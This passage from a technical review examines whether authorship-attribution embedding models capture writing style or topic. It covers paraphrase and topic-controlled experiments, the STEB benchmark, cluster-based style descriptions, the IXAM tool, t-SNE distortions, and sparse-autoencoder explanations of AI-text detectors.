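Wang and colleagues compare absolute losses, which slightly disadvantages the authorship model on Reddit, where SBERT could lose only 0.043. Comparing proportional losses leads to the same conclusion. After paraphrasing, the authorship model was no better than SBERT on Reddit and worse on the other two datasets, so nearly all of its advantage came from something the paraphraser destroyed.

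Paraphrasing probably hurts the authorship models mostly because it changes style. An automatic measure of meaning gave the paraphrases scores similar to those of sentence pairs that people had judged to be paraphrases, and how far an author fell in the ranking had almost no relation to how well the meaning had survived. But a paraphraser also replaces topic words. If a model recognised a reviewer by the word "espresso", changing it to "coffee" would make the reviewer harder to recognise but barely affect the meaning score. The comparison with SBERT does not settle whether style or topic is responsible, because SBERT's training makes it tolerant of synonyms.

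SBERT's losses suggest that general-purpose embeddings also contain some information about style. *Embedding Style Beyond Topics* (2025) supports this. It found that changes in style affect how widely language-model embeddings spread out, in addition to the more familiar effect of topic.

Training on more authors did not change the balance between style and content. Models trained on about 100,000, 1 million and 5 million Reddit users scored 0.188, 0.263 and 0.293, and each lost about 90% of its score under paraphrasing. Wang and colleagues infer from the growing absolute loss that better attribution comes at least partly from greater sensitivity to style. The constant proportion suggests that the score left after paraphrasing, which presumably depends on content, grew at about the same rate as the score lost.

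All these figures are averages over thousands of searches, so a model that relies mostly on style may still match a particular pair of texts by topic. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments cannot identify the features behind a single prediction.

### Applying the model to topics and styles directly

In their last experiment, Wang and colleagues measured how well the similarities from the model trained on Reddit, without further training, separated texts with different labels. They used a collection of financial news labelled by topic and another collection labelled by style, which included Shakespeare, James Joyce, the Bible, poetry, song lyrics and social media posts. The authorship model separated the styles better than SBERT did, but the topics less well.

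This is what one would expect of a model that mainly represents style, but it only ranks the two models against each other. The labels don't isolate style either, since the Bible and social media also differ in subject, and some journalists may write mostly about one topic. The model trained on the fewest authors was the best of the three at separating these broad styles but the worst at identifying individual authors, so sensitivity to poetry or formal prose is a poor guide to how well a model captures one person's habits.

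### Drawing the wrong answers from the same conversation

One can also change which pairs of texts a model learns from, instead of altering the texts. Wegmann, Schraagen and Nguyen (2022), in *Same Author or Just Same Topic?*, trained versions of RoBERTa on Reddit comments. Every version used the same pairs of comments by one author, but the different-author pairs came from anywhere in the data, from the same subreddit (a Reddit forum on one subject) or from the same conversation, depending on the version. Two people arguing in a thread about open relationships will both mention relationships, so a model has to tell them apart some other way.

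They tested each version on all three kinds of pair. The scores are AUCs, where guessing gives 0.5.

| Different-author pairs in training | Tested on pairs from anywhere | Tested within a subreddit | Tested within a conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| From anywhere | 0.79 | 0.63 | 0.58 |
| Same subreddit | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.68 |
| Same conversation | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.69 |

The version without topic control scores best on the easy test and worst on the other two, so much of its 0.79 on the easy test must come from topic. But its 0.58 on the hardest test may understate how much style it had learned. In that test, the two texts in every different-author pair came from the same conversation, but this was true of only 27% of same-author pairs. A shared topic was therefore evidence against a shared author, and relying on topic pushed a model towards wrong answers.

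The same imbalance in training could teach a model simply to treat shared content as a sign that two texts have different authors. Wegmann and colleagues think this did not happen, because if it had, their conversation-trained model's scores would have differed more across the three tests.

They also devised a test of whether a model matches sentences by style or by content. Suppose the model is given "cant believe the trains late again lol". It has to choose between "I was dismayed that the train was delayed once more", which has the same content in a different style, and "anyone know a good pizza place", which has the same style but different content. The second is correct. Random choices would score 0.5. RoBERTa scored 0.05 before any authorship training, so it almost always chose the sentence with the same content. Training on authors without topic control raised the score to 0.24, and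 the best conversation-trained version reached 0.42.

That version still chose content more often than style overall. It scored above 0.5 only on formality (0.69). It scored 0.24 on simple versus complex sentences and about 0.04 on both contractions such as "don't" and replacing letters with numbers. The test is hard because the wrong answer usually shares many words with the anchor.

Wegmann and colleagues then grouped comments by their vectors to see what the model had learned. Almost all the comments in one group lacked final punctuation. Another group contained most of the comments that used a lower-case "i" for "I". In a third, 90% of the comments used a curly apostrophe instead of a straight one. These features reflect form rather than topic, though a curly apostrophe may come from the writer's phone rather than from habit.

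Topic control also leaves some content in place. If one comment in a conversation mentions "my husband" and another mentions "my wife", the same person is very unlikely to have written both, and a model can learn to use this difference.

### Evidence that embeddings follow meaning

Terreau and colleagues reached the less favourable conclusion that recent author embeddings mostly reflect meaning. They represented each of 664 Project Gutenberg writers, 500 bloggers and 47 singers by a single vector, and trained a regression to predict 301 stylistic features from it, including the frequencies of letters, punctuation marks and function words. Two models built to represent authors predicted the features worst, and general sentence encoders beat them on almost every group of features. A classifier could also recover an author's main topic, out of ten, with an accuracy of 0.73 to 0.81.

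This does not contradict Wang and colleagues, because neither of the two author models was LUAR. Both built on Doc2Vec, an older method that learns vectors for documents by predicting their words. The topic scores also only weakly support the conclusion. One of the two author models had the lowest topic accuracy of all four models tested, so capturing topic unusually well can't explain why it captured style poorly.

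Alshomary and colleagues examined a version of LUAR that they had trained further on posts from online forums. They measured how far apart each pair of authors was in the model's vectors, in topic and in style. The distances between the vectors correlated fairly strongly with the distances in topic and more strongly with those in style. However, their list of 1,470 style features, which a language model had written, included "mathematical equations". A person who writes equations is probably writing about mathematics or physics, so part of the correlation with style may be a correlation with topic. Because the two correlations overlap, they also don't show how much each factor contributes separately, which an encoding probe would be better suited to measure.

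### The STEB benchmark

*STEB* (Rivera Soto, Wegmann and Aggazzotti, 2026) compares 40 ways of representing texts on 96 datasets. It again measures retrieval by mean reciprocal rank, and it tests content independence with an extended version of the choice between style and content. In some of its verification tests, the model has to decide whether the same person wrote two neighbouring passages from a document with several authors. Topic helps in the easy version of these tests but not in the hard version.

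| Representation | Retrieval | Easy verification (AUC) | Hard verification (AUC) | Content independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LUAR | 0.776 | 0.866 | 0.612 | 0.106 |
| Wegmann and colleagues' topic-controlled model | 0.459 | 0.794 | 0.656 | 0.323 |
| StyleDistance, trained on artificial examples that separate style from topic | 0.496 | 0.755 | 0.622 | 0.442 |
| Jina Embeddings v3, trained for meaning | 0.474 | 0.888 | 0.448 | 0.055 |
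| GPT-2 XL, a general language model | 0.288 | 0.539 | 0.495 | 0.291 |
| Function-word counts | 0.431 | 0.684 | 0.523 | 0.095 |

LUAR has the best retrieval score of all 40, but its content independence is about a third of the topic-controlled model's. The ranking on verification also depends on the role of topic. LUAR beats the topic-controlled model on the easy pairs but does worse on the hard ones. Jina, which represents meaning, beats both on the easy pairs and does worse than guessing on the hard ones, so a good result on the easy pairs is little evidence that a model represents style. LUAR's score of 0.612 on the hard pairs is modest, but topic cannot explain it.

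A low content-independence score does not prove that a representation follows topic. Function-word counts contain very little information about topic, yet they score slightly lower than LUAR. A more likely reason for their low score is that the wrong answer is usually a rewording of the anchor that keeps many of its small words and much of its structure. Many of the test items are also single sentences, while LUAR was trained on collections of texts, and Wang and colleagues argue that a writer's style only becomes visible over a longer stretch. A high score can also mislead. GPT-2 XL scores close to the topic-controlled model on content independence, although it can barely verify authors. StyleDistance was trained on two of the eleven datasets behind the score, and without them its lead over the topic-controlled model shrinks to about two points.

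Rivera Soto and colleagues conclude that no single representation is best, and that models that keep some information about content perform best where author and topic are correlated. The hard pairs and the paraphrasing experiment are better evidence about LUAR than the figure of 0.106. Together they indicate that LUAR represents both style and topic, and that the texts being compared determine which one decides the verdict.

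### When topic is good evidence

High accuracy and content independence pull apart because topic often does identify authors. Let $s$ be how similar two texts are in style and $t$ how similar they are in topic. If the two vary independently among same-author pairs, and also among different-author pairs, their evidence multiplies:

$$\frac{P(s,t \mid \text{same author})}{P(s,t \mid \text{different authors})} = \frac{P(s \mid \text{same author})}{P(s \mid \text{different authors})} \times \frac{P(t \mid \text{same author})}{P(t \mid \text{different authors})}$$

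In Wegmann and colleagues' data, the two comments shared a subreddit in 56% of same-author pairs, compared with about 1% of different-author pairs drawn without regard to subreddit. Sharing a subreddit therefore multiplies the odds of a common author by about 56. If the style of the two comments multiplies the odds by another 4, the combined factor is 224, and a model that ignored topic would discard most of this evidence. But if every candidate posts in that subreddit, sharing it doesn't help identify the author, and its factor is 1. A model that learned the factor of 56 in training will then greatly overestimate the odds of a common author.

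Wang and colleagues accept topic as a legitimate clue in some cases, such as when an author discusses only a narrow range of subjects on a forum. Wang's survey gives the example of a set of Reuters articles in which each journalist covers a fixed beat. When Malik and Awan had a language model heavily rewrite blog posts, LUAR's attribution accuracy fell by 66.5 percentage points. The same rewriting left accuracy on the Reuters articles unchanged, apparently because the beat was enough to identify the journalist.

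Whether topic is sound evidence of authorship depends on why the texts share it. An editor trying to identify the reporter behind an unsigned story can reasonably use its topic, because reporters often cover regular beats. An investigator tracing an anonymous threat against a company can learn little from its topic, because the threat had to be about the company and all the suspects may have written about the company. Topic is also easy to imitate, since anyone can write about another person's favourite subject.

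An explanation tool for these models therefore has to be able to identify topics. A tool that can only describe style would give the editor a false reason for a correct verdict, and the investigator would not learn from it that the verdict was unsafe.

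## How can regions of the vector space be turned into descriptions of writing style?

A text's vector means little except in relation to other vectors, so one way to explain it is to look at texts with nearby vectors. Unlike probing, this doesn't require anyone to name a property in advance. It still requires reading the nearby texts and working out what they have in common, which researchers have left to either the user or a language model.

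### Showing the most similar training texts

Setzu and colleagues left the interpretation to the user. They trained classifiers to decide whether Dante wrote a Latin passage, then measured the straight-line distance from a new passage's vector to that of every training passage. The nearest passage with the predicted label, called the "factual", illustrates the predicted class. The nearest passage with the other label, called the "counterfactual", gives an idea of what would have to change for the classifier to predict that label instead.

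The test passage came from a letter by Pier della Vigna, chancellor to the Emperor Frederick II, about an episode of the crusade in the Holy Land. The factual was a letter in which Giovanni Boccaccio tells a Sicilian official about a stay in Naples. The counterfactual was a letter in which Dante refuses to return to Florence on humiliating terms. The RoBERTa network and the linear classifier based on character sequences both picked these two letters.

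The only labels in this task were "Dante" and "not Dante", so the factual for Pier's letter can be any nearby text by someone other than Dante. The network was not trained to tell Pier and Boccaccio apart. The match with Boccaccio therefore does not mean that either classifier confused the two authors, and it is not evidence of who wrote the letter.

It is less clear why the two letters were similar. Setzu and colleagues first thought that the themes could hardly be more different, then found references to religious orders and politics in both. A determined reader could probably find something in common between most pairs of medieval letters. For the linear classifier, the search also used the raw frequencies of character sequences and ignored the weights learned in training, so the neighbours reflect its input more than its decisions. Setzu and colleagues admit that users could take a long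 time to find the similarities, and suggest highlighting the features that make the texts similar.

### Describing groups of authors

Alshomary and colleagues used a language model to describe the writing style of each region. They hypothesised that each region of an authorship model's vector space represents a particular style, so a description of the region also describes the texts in it. They used 15,822 training posts by 4,142 authors from online forums on subjects ranging from board games to physics. They applied the method to LUAR and to a version of LUAR that they had fine-tuned on these posts.

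Alshomary and colleagues begin by averaging the vectors of each author's posts, about four per author, to get one vector per author. A clustering program, DBSCAN, then groups authors whose vectors are densely packed together and leaves isolated ones ungrouped. Each group's average vector, its centroid, represents that region. They tried several clustering programs and chose DBSCAN because error rates on a separate set of posts stopped improving much when other programs produced more clusters.

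Next, a small language model, llama3-8b, labels each training post by listing attributes of its style at four levels: word forms, syntax, meaning and the organisation of the text. GPT-3.5 shortens the lists. Another program merges descriptions that imply each other, and a last step reduces them to key phrases. This produces the list of 1,470 features, such as "passive voice".

Each cluster then gets a weight for every feature:

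$$w(f,c) = \frac{\text{frequency of feature } f \text{ in the posts of cluster } c}{\text{frequency of feature } f \text{ in all training posts}}$$

A weight of 2 means the feature is twice as common in the cluster as in the training set. To describe a new text, the method computes the cosine similarity between the text's vector and each centroid, and reports the features with the highest weights in the nearest clusters. To explain why the model attributes two texts to the same author, it combines the features of the clusters nearest to each text.

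### An example with three clusters

Suppose each vector has two numbers and there are three clusters of equal size, with centroids P = (1, 0), Q = (0.6, 0.8) and R = (0, 1). An author whose two posts lie at (0.5, 0.9) and (0.7, 0.7) has the average (0.6, 0.8), which is the centroid of Q. The table gives the share of posts with each feature, with the weight in brackets.

| Feature | All posts | Cluster P | Cluster Q | Cluster R |
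|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numbered steps | 10% | 24% (2.4) | 3% (0.3) | 3% (0.3) |
| Rhetorical questions | 10% | 4% (0.4) | 21% (2.1) | 5% (0.5) |
| Vivid imagery | 15% | 5% (0.3) | 10% (0.7) | 30% (2.0) |
| Informal tone | 60% | 50% (0.8) | 60% (1.0) | 70% (1.2) |

Informal tone is the most common feature in all three clusters, so ranking features by frequency alone would put it first in each. Dividing a feature's frequency within a cluster by its overall frequency shows which features are distinctive of that cluster.

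Suppose a new text has the vector (0.8, 0.6). The centroids and this vector all have length 1, so each cosine similarity is the sum of the products of matching coordinates. It is 0.80 for P, 0.48 + 0.48 = 0.96 for Q, and 0.60 for R. The nearest cluster is Q, so the method labels the text as using rhetorical questions.

That description may be false of the new text, because it is drawn from the text's neighbours. Only 21% of the posts in Q contain a rhetorical question, and no step of the method checks whether the new text does. This is a serious weakness in traceability, because a reader may find nothing in the text that supports the description.

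### How well do the clusters reproduce the model's verdicts?

The three similarities (0.80, 0.96, 0.60) can also serve as a new vector for the text, with one number per cluster. Alshomary and colleagues call the space of such vectors interpretable because each number refers to a region with a description. They tested this space by comparing pairs of texts twice, once with the model's own vectors and once with the new ones.

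In the example, suppose we compare the new text with texts at (0.96, 0.28) and (0.28, 0.96). The similarities are 0.94 and 0.80 in the original space, and 0.96 and 0.89 in the new one. The order is the same, but the gap is half as large, which makes the two comparisons harder to tell apart.

Alshomary and colleagues measured agreement by Pearson's correlation, which is 1 if the two sets of scores rise and fall together along a straight line and 0 if they have no linear relation. They also measured how much accuracy the model loses when it uses the new space. For comparison, they built spaces from two existing collections of named styles, xSLUE and LISA, and from randomly chosen points.

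| Space | Correlation (LUAR) | Rise in equal error rate (LUAR) | Fall in average precision (LUAR) | Correlation (fine-tuned) | Rise in equal error rate (fine-tuned) | Fall in average precision (fine-tuned) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Described clusters | 0.79 | 0.03 | 0.14 | 0.79 | 0.04 | 0.16 |
| LISA, 57 styles | 0.56 | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.23 | 0.14 | 0.24 |
| xSLUE, 18 styles | 0.39 | 0.17 | 0.27 | 0.29 | 0.20 | 0.34 |
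| Random points | 0.31 | 0.18 | 0.15 | 0.38 | 0.20 | 0.19 |

The clusters have the best result in every column, but a correlation of 0.79 means that a straight-line fit accounts for only about 62% (0.79 squared) of the variation in the model's scores.

Using the described space in place of the models' own vectors raises the error rate, measured as a share of all pairs. LUAR's rate rises by half, from 0.06 to 0.09, and the fine-tuned model's triples, from 0.02 to 0.06. If an investigator compared an anonymous letter with 10,000 people who did not write it, the fine-tuned model would wrongly accept about 200 of them with its own vectors and about 600 with the described space. This increase cancels the benefit of fine-tuning, since unmodified LUAR also has an error rate of 0.06 with its own vectors.

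The method does less well on average precision, the better measure for that kind of search. LUAR's average precision falls from 0.49 to 0.35, and random points do almost as well, at 0.34. The clusters' advantage over xSLUE and LISA may also be partly due to the set-up. Alshomary and colleagues note that both accuracy measures favour a larger number of clusters, and the two rival spaces have only 57 and 18 axes. The clusters also come from the same forums as the test posts, while LISA, for example, uses posts from Reddit.

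A more basic limit is that the style descriptions play no part in this test. The new vectors contain only similarities to centroids, so shuffling the descriptions at random would leave every number in the table unchanged. The 0.79 is evidence that the clusters are good reference points in the model's space, but not that "rhetorical questions" is the right name for one of them. Raters did find that the descriptions fitted new texts somewhat better than descriptions of distant clusters did. But agreement between scores does not establish faithfulness, and Alshomary and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test for it.

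### Where the names come from

xSLUE and LISA are examples of a top-down approach. A researcher starts with a named style, collects texts that show it, and averages their vectors to find where that style lies in the model's space. Alshomary and colleagues used 100 texts per style for xSLUE and an average of 377 for LISA. They took the idea from *Interpreting Embedding Spaces by Conceptualization* (2022), in which Simhi and Markovitch map general-purpose embeddings onto concepts from Wikipedia's categories and can make the set of concepts coarser or finer as needed.

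The top-down approach gives each axis a clear meaning, because the name comes before the vector, but the model may not represent the chosen styles at all. On the fine-tuned model, both collections of named styles agreed with the model's scores less well than random points did. Alshomary and colleagues work bottom-up, finding the regions first and naming them afterwards. Few of their 1,470 features matched anything in xSLUE or LISA, and they see this as a reason to discover features in the training texts.

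They argue that working bottom-up makes both the regions and the style features relevant to the model's predictions. This is true of the regions, which come from the model's vectors, but a language model generated the features from the posts without access to those vectors. If LUAR groups some authors because they all write about car repair, llama3-8b's output may still describe short sentences and a friendly tone. Kim and Jurgens (2026) make this objection in *Interpreting Style Representations via Style-Eliciting Prompts* and add that language models' descriptions miss nuances of style and sometimes include features that aren't in the text.

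Their experiment supports the second point. They had language models answer questions from websites while following one to ten style instructions from a list of 1,010, such as "use antithesis for effect". They then asked another model, Ministral-8B, to describe the style of each answer, and compared its description with the instructions. On all three similarity measures, the descriptions matched the instructions less closely than instructions drawn at random from the same list did.

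Format partly explains the result, since a random set of instructions at least has the right wording and length. But a prompt that told Ministral-8B to match the format also did worse than chance. The experiment shows that a model about the size of llama3-8b often misses features that someone deliberately put into a text. It doesn't show that the descriptions were false, because a description can be accurate without mentioning the instruction that produced the text. Kim and Jurgens got much closer matches by training a decoder to produce the description from the style vector itself.

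To check whether llama3-8b describes texts consistently, Alshomary and colleagues asked it repeatedly about the same author's posts, varying the wording, and kept a running average of the styles it named. The average stopped changing noticeably after about 20 rounds. This is weak evidence of consistency, because each new answer changes a running average less, so the average would settle even if the answers were random. To limit costs, the researchers asked only once per post in the main experiment.

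Descriptions also lose information that the texts contain. *Author Representation Strategies for Zero-Shot Authorship Attribution* (2026) had language models attribute texts using either samples of each author's writing or short descriptions of their style. The descriptions were useful, but preserved less of what distinguishes one author from another than the samples did. This is a reason to show the neighbouring texts alongside any description of them.

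### Letting the user choose the region

*IXAM* (Alshomary, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025) replaces the fixed clusters with regions that the user selects. The tool of the same name works with any authorship model that produces vectors. The user supplies texts by a "mystery author" and three candidates, plus a background collection of other authors. IXAM draws all of them as points on a two-dimensional map, and the user zooms in on an area of interest.

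It then describes that area in two ways. GPT-4o reads texts by up to ten authors there and lists the style features they share. Gram2vec, a program that measures how often grammatical features occur, lists the most frequent ones in the same area. The user can click on a feature to highlight the passages that show it in the texts of the mystery author and the candidates. Highlighting partly fixes the weakness of the cluster method, because the user can check whether a text has the features found in neighbouring texts. A rule-based program finds the passages for Gram2vec's features, but GPT-4o finds the passages for the features it listed, so the user relies on the same model both to identify a feature and to locate it.

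Alshomary, Bhatnagar and colleagues demonstrate the tool on Wegmann and colleagues' topic-controlled model. The mystery author and candidate 3 appear close together on the map, away from the other candidates. GPT-4o lists exclamations, expressions of uncertainty and direct address to the reader, and Gram2vec adds punctuation patterns, including quotation marks. The highlighted passages are most common in the texts of the mystery author and candidate 3, so the explanation looks convincing.

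However, the two also share topics. Both discuss whether Python dictionaries keep their items in order, and both write about Android apps, while the other candidates write about music, pets, films and racism. Wegmann and colleagues' model relies on topic less than most models do, but it still relies on it somewhat, so the shared topics could have contributed to the match. IXAM would be unlikely to report this, because it prompts GPT-4o only for features of writing style.

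The prompt also includes no texts from outside the selected area, so GPT-4o cannot identify which of the shared features are distinctive. The fixed descriptions used as a baseline for IXAM have the same problem. In the paper's example, GPT-4o described the cluster nearest to each of the four authors, and all four descriptions mention an informal or conversational style, which almost everyone on Reddit shares. The original cluster method uses weights to filter out such common features.

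The background collection also raises a doubt about the hypothesis behind both tools. Alshomary, Bhatnagar and colleagues sampled 10,000 Reddit authors and kept only the 2,252 who belonged to a cluster, so at the settings they used, more than three quarters lay outside every dense region. If that is typical, most authors are not in a region with a style of its own, and describing them by the nearest cluster is an approximation. In a small study, three users preferred IXAM to the fixed descriptions, but its creators warn that its explanations may be plausible without being faithful.

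### What a t-SNE map distorts

IXAM draws its map with t-SNE, a 2008 method for showing points with hundreds of coordinates on a flat surface. In *Stop Misusing t-SNE and UMAP for Visual Analytics*, Jeon, Park and colleagues (2025) reviewed 136 papers on visual data analysis and found t-SNE in 75 of them.

For each text $i$, t-SNE first calculates how strongly every other text $j$ counts as its neighbour:

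$$p_{j|i} = \frac{\exp(-d_{ij}^2 / 2\sigma_i^2)}{\sum_{k \neq i} \exp(-d_{ik}^2 / 2\sigma_i^2)}$$

Here $d_{ij}$ is the distance between the two vectors. t-SNE sets the width $\sigma_i$ separately for each text so that every text has about the same effective number of neighbours. The user chooses this number, called the perplexity. t-SNE then averages the values for the two directions, defines a similar measure of closeness on the map, and moves the points until the two sets of values match as closely as possible.

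Because $\sigma_i$ adapts to each text's surroundings, t-SNE spreads out dense groups and shrinks loose ones. In *How to Use t-SNE Effectively*, Wattenberg, Viégas and Johnson (2016) mapped two clusters, one ten times as spread out as the other, and they came out about the same size. They also mapped three clusters, with one pair five times as far apart as another, and at low perplexities all three looked equally far apart. Random points formed apparent clusters at a perplexity of 2. Wattenberg et al. advise comparing several maps with different perplexities.

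A map can also make a group look much more separate than it is. *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* (Bergam, Snoeck and Verma, 2025) proves that any map with clear clusters could have come from data in which the clusters barely differ. This is because adding a constant $C$ to every squared distance multiplies each term in the formula's numerator and denominator by the same factor, $\exp(-C/2\sigma_i^2)$, which cancels out.

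For an authorship model whose vectors have length 1, the squared distance between two texts is 2 minus twice their cosine similarity, so adding a constant to every squared distance lowers every similarity by half that constant. Suppose the mystery author has a similarity of 0.90 to candidate 3 and 0.60 to everyone else. If every similarity in the collection were 0.50 lower, making these 0.40 and 0.10, t-SNE could produce exactly the same map, with the same tight group. But with the threshold of 0.735 that suited LUAR on Amazon reviews, the model would attribute the mystery texts and candidate 3's texts to the same author in the first case and to different authors in the second.

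t-SNE may also misplace authors with unusual styles. Bergam and colleagues prove that it cannot place any point very far from all the others, however extreme that point is in the original data. On a set of financial records, t-SNE mixed fraudulent users in with ordinary ones, while a simpler projection, principal component analysis (PCA), kept them mostly apart. An author who writes like no one in the background collection may therefore appear beside some group on IXAM's map, and the user would get a description of that group's style. Jeon and colleagues are more positive about using t-SNE to spot outliers, citing a study in which people did this better with t-SNE than with PCA. The two findings are compatible if t-SNE shows that a point is separate but not how far away it is.

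The choice of background texts matters too. Bergam and colleagues mapped RoBERTa vectors of 2,225 BBC news articles, which formed groups by subject. Adding 220 artificial points, placed to be the nearest neighbours of many articles, halved a standard measure of how well the map separated the subjects. An ordinary background collection is unlikely to contain points chosen to do this much damage, but the experiment shows that a map can depend heavily on texts unrelated to the case.

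Jeon and colleagues conclude that t-SNE is suitable for finding a point's neighbours and identifying clusters, but not for judging distances, density or how well groups are separated. IXAM uses t-SNE to select the area around the mystery author, which is a search for neighbours. But Alshomary, Bhatnagar and colleagues also want users to inspect the distances between the mystery author and the candidates. The model's own similarity scores are a better guide to those distances. IXAM could also use these scores to find the ten background authors most similar to the mystery author, and GPT-4o could describe those without a map.

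## Can the features a model has learned be found without naming them in advance?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that can break down a single vector without a list of properties to look for. It rewrites the vector as a sum of a few directions, picked from a large set it has learned from many such vectors. Each direction, called a feature, ideally corresponds to one concept, which researchers try to name only after training.

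### Splitting a vector into features

A single number in a hidden state often responds to several unrelated things. The likely reason is that a network represents more concepts than its hidden state has numbers, so concepts have to share them. An SAE therefore has many more features than the hidden state has numbers. It consists of an encoder and a decoder:

$$z = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}h + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{h} = W_{\text{dec}}z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

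The encoder turns the hidden state $h$ into a long list $z$ of activations, one for each feature. The function $\sigma$ replaces negative values with zero. The decoder multiplies each feature's direction, a column of $W_{\text{dec}}$, by the feature's activation. It adds up the results and a constant to get $\hat{h}$, an approximation of the hidden state. Training minimises the loss

$$L = \lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1$$

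The first term is the squared error of the approximation. The second is the sparsity penalty, a constant $\lambda$ times the sum of the activations, which pushes most activations to zero.

For example, suppose the hidden state is (3, 4) and the SAE has three directions: (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). It can rebuild the hidden state exactly as 3 times the first direction plus 4 times the second, or as 5 times the third. The activations add up to 7 in the first case and 5 in the second, so the penalty is lower when the SAE uses only the third direction. All directions have length 1, because otherwise the SAE could reduce the penalty by making its directions longer and its activations smaller.

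Newer versions enforce sparsity more directly. A TopK SAE keeps only the $k$ largest activations, and a JumpReLU SAE learns a threshold for each feature and sets any activation below it to zero.

### How features get their labels

An SAE can have tens of thousands of features, so researchers usually have a language model label them. In *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders*, Dugan, McDougall and colleagues (2026) grouped documents by how strongly a feature responded to them. They then gave Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite ten excerpts from across the groups, with the words that activated the feature marked, and the model returned a label of at most 20 words.

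The second step tested the label. The same model received the label and 50 marked excerpts, and predicted which group each excerpt came from. The label's score is the rank correlation between the predicted and true groups, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no relation.

Most SAEs work on the hidden state at a single word, whereas LUAR and similar models produce one vector for a whole text or collection. The closest test on such vectors used a search engine that compares a query's vector with those of passages. Park, Kim and Ko (2025), in *Decoding Dense Embeddings*, trained SAEs on the vectors of 8.8 million passages. They then gave people the labels and strengths of one passage's active features, and people picked out that passage from ten 94% of the time. When given the labels for a query and two passages, people also correctly predicted, at least 90% of the time, which passage the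 search engine ranked higher.

These explanations left out some of what the search engine uses. With about 32 active features per passage, the rebuilt vectors had a mean reciprocal rank of 0.328, against 0.411 for the originals. Allowing 128 features raised this to 0.371 but made the features harder to interpret. The features in Park and colleagues' examples describe subject matter, such as salaries or inflation. Kim and Jurgens's experiment suggests that style may be harder to label.

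### Turning a detector into a readable classifier

Detecting AI-written text is authorship attribution with two candidates, human and machine. Schools and journals use detectors for this, and a student accused of cheating has good reason to ask what the accusation is based on. *Feature-Level Insights into Artificial Text Detection with Sparse Autoencoders* (Kuznetsov, Kushnareva and colleagues, 2025) used the SAE features of a general language model to study how AI text differs from human text. Dugan and colleagues later built a detector from such features.

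They first trained Gemma 2 2B, a small language model, to separate human from AI text, using about 611,000 documents from the COLING collection. They then trained SAEs on the hidden states at four of its layers, with 16,384 features per layer. Next, they labelled the features and discarded those whose labels scored below 0.7, which left about 16,900. Finally, they trained a logistic regression on the remaining features' highest activations in each document. A penalty on the weights sets most of them to zero, so an average of 42 features contribute to a classification.

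Dugan and colleagues also built two versions that skip the first stage and use the hidden states of the original Gemma model, which was not trained to detect AI text. One uses published SAEs unchanged, and the other adapts them to the detection texts. The table gives AUCs for all three versions, for the neural detector, and for a logistic regression on Gram2vec's grammatical frequencies. The first column uses held-out texts from the same pool as the training texts, and the others use separate collections.

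| System | COLING, same pool | COLING, second set | COLING, third set | RAID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural detector | 0.998 | 0.925 | 0.856 | 0.936 |
| Gram2vec | 0.819 | 0.801 | 0.777 | 0.775 |
| Converted detector | 0.992 | 0.911 | 0.824 | 0.920 |
| Original Gemma, published SAEs | 0.952 | 0.938 | 0.882 | 0.930 |
| Original Gemma, adapted SAEs | 0.969 | 0.968 | 0.953 | 0.945 |

The converted detector nearly matches the neural one and far outperforms Gram2vec on texts like those used in training. Both the converted and neural detectors perform worse on new collections. The performance of the version with adapted SAEs drops much less, so training Gemma as a detector may have made its hidden states depend too much on peculiarities of the training texts.

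Removing the poorly labelled features usually lowered performance only slightly. The exception was the version with published SAEs, whose AUC on the third COLING set fell from 0.942 to 0.882.

Gram2vec performs worse partly because of the simple classifier. With decision trees, which can combine features, its AUC rose to 0.931 on familiar texts but stayed below 0.84 on the other collections.

For someone accused, the false alarm rate matters more than the AUC. When each system is set to wrongly flag 5% of human texts, the converted detector catches 49% of the AI texts in the third COLING set, the neural detector 53%, and the version with adapted SAEs 89%. The AI texts in these collections come from GPT-4o and other models from 2024 or earlier, so the results don't show how well these systems detect text from current models.

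### Which system do the explanations describe?

The new classifier scores a text by adding a constant to the contributions of its features. For one human-written review of a machine-learning paper, the features pointing towards AI added 0.94, those pointing towards a human subtracted 3.90, and the constant added 0.53. The total of −2.43 corresponds to an 8% probability that the text is AI-written. These terms are the whole calculation from the features onwards, so a list of them is faithful to the classifier by construction.

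The new classifier's explanations are not necessarily faithful to the neural detector, because the classifier replaces the detector and explains only its own decisions. The two systems have similar AUCs, but they can still disagree about a particular essay, or agree for different reasons. If a university's neural detector had flagged the essay, the converted detector would give a second opinion and the reasons for it, but would not explain the original flag. The two versions built on the original Gemma model are even further removed from the detector, because they do not use it at all.

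A university could avoid this problem by using the new classifier to make the decision. The features would still not be traceable, because a reader can't work out from the text how strongly an essay activates a feature of layer 17.

### Rewriting a feature away

The sums are exact, so the weak point is the labels. Dugan and colleagues tested the labels on 1,000 documents from COLING and 1,000 peer reviews of machine-learning papers, half human-written and half AI-written. They compared a feature's stated importance, which is the change in the score when its activation is set to zero, with the change after a language model rewrote the document to remove only what the label described. With accurate labels and clean rewrites, the two changes would be equal.

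The rank correlation between the two across features was between 0.36 and 0.62 on the mixed COLING texts and between 0.69 and 0.81 on the peer reviews. Discarding poorly labelled features raised the correlation in every case. For the converted detector, it rose from 0.54 to 0.62 on the mixed texts and from 0.69 to 0.80 on the reviews. Among the remaining features, those with the best labels also had the highest agreement.

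Faulty labels only partly explain the lower figures on mixed text. Many common features there respond to punctuation and sentence boundaries, which are hard to remove in a rewrite without changing the meaning. The rewrites also affected other features. For the converted detector, they changed the targeted feature by an average of 63% of its usual activation and the other active features by 27%. Dozens of other features were active, so their combined effect on the score could exceed that of the target.

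A rank correlation also ignores the size of the effects. One feature of the converted detector had a stated importance of 0.23, but rewriting the text to remove it changed the score by 1.60, about seven times as much. The explanations are therefore better at ranking features than at predicting how much a change to the text would change the score.

### What the audit found

Every trained classifier, including the one using Gram2vec, was almost perfect on the peer reviews. Dugan and colleagues took this as a sign that something in the data made the task too easy, and examined the most influential features of the converted detectors. Several were formatting marks that appear almost exclusively in one class. The table shows how many reviews activated some of these features, out of 106,413 written by humans and the same number by each AI model.

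| Label (shortened) | Human reviews | AI reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Double colons after a bold section heading | 11 | 54,293 |
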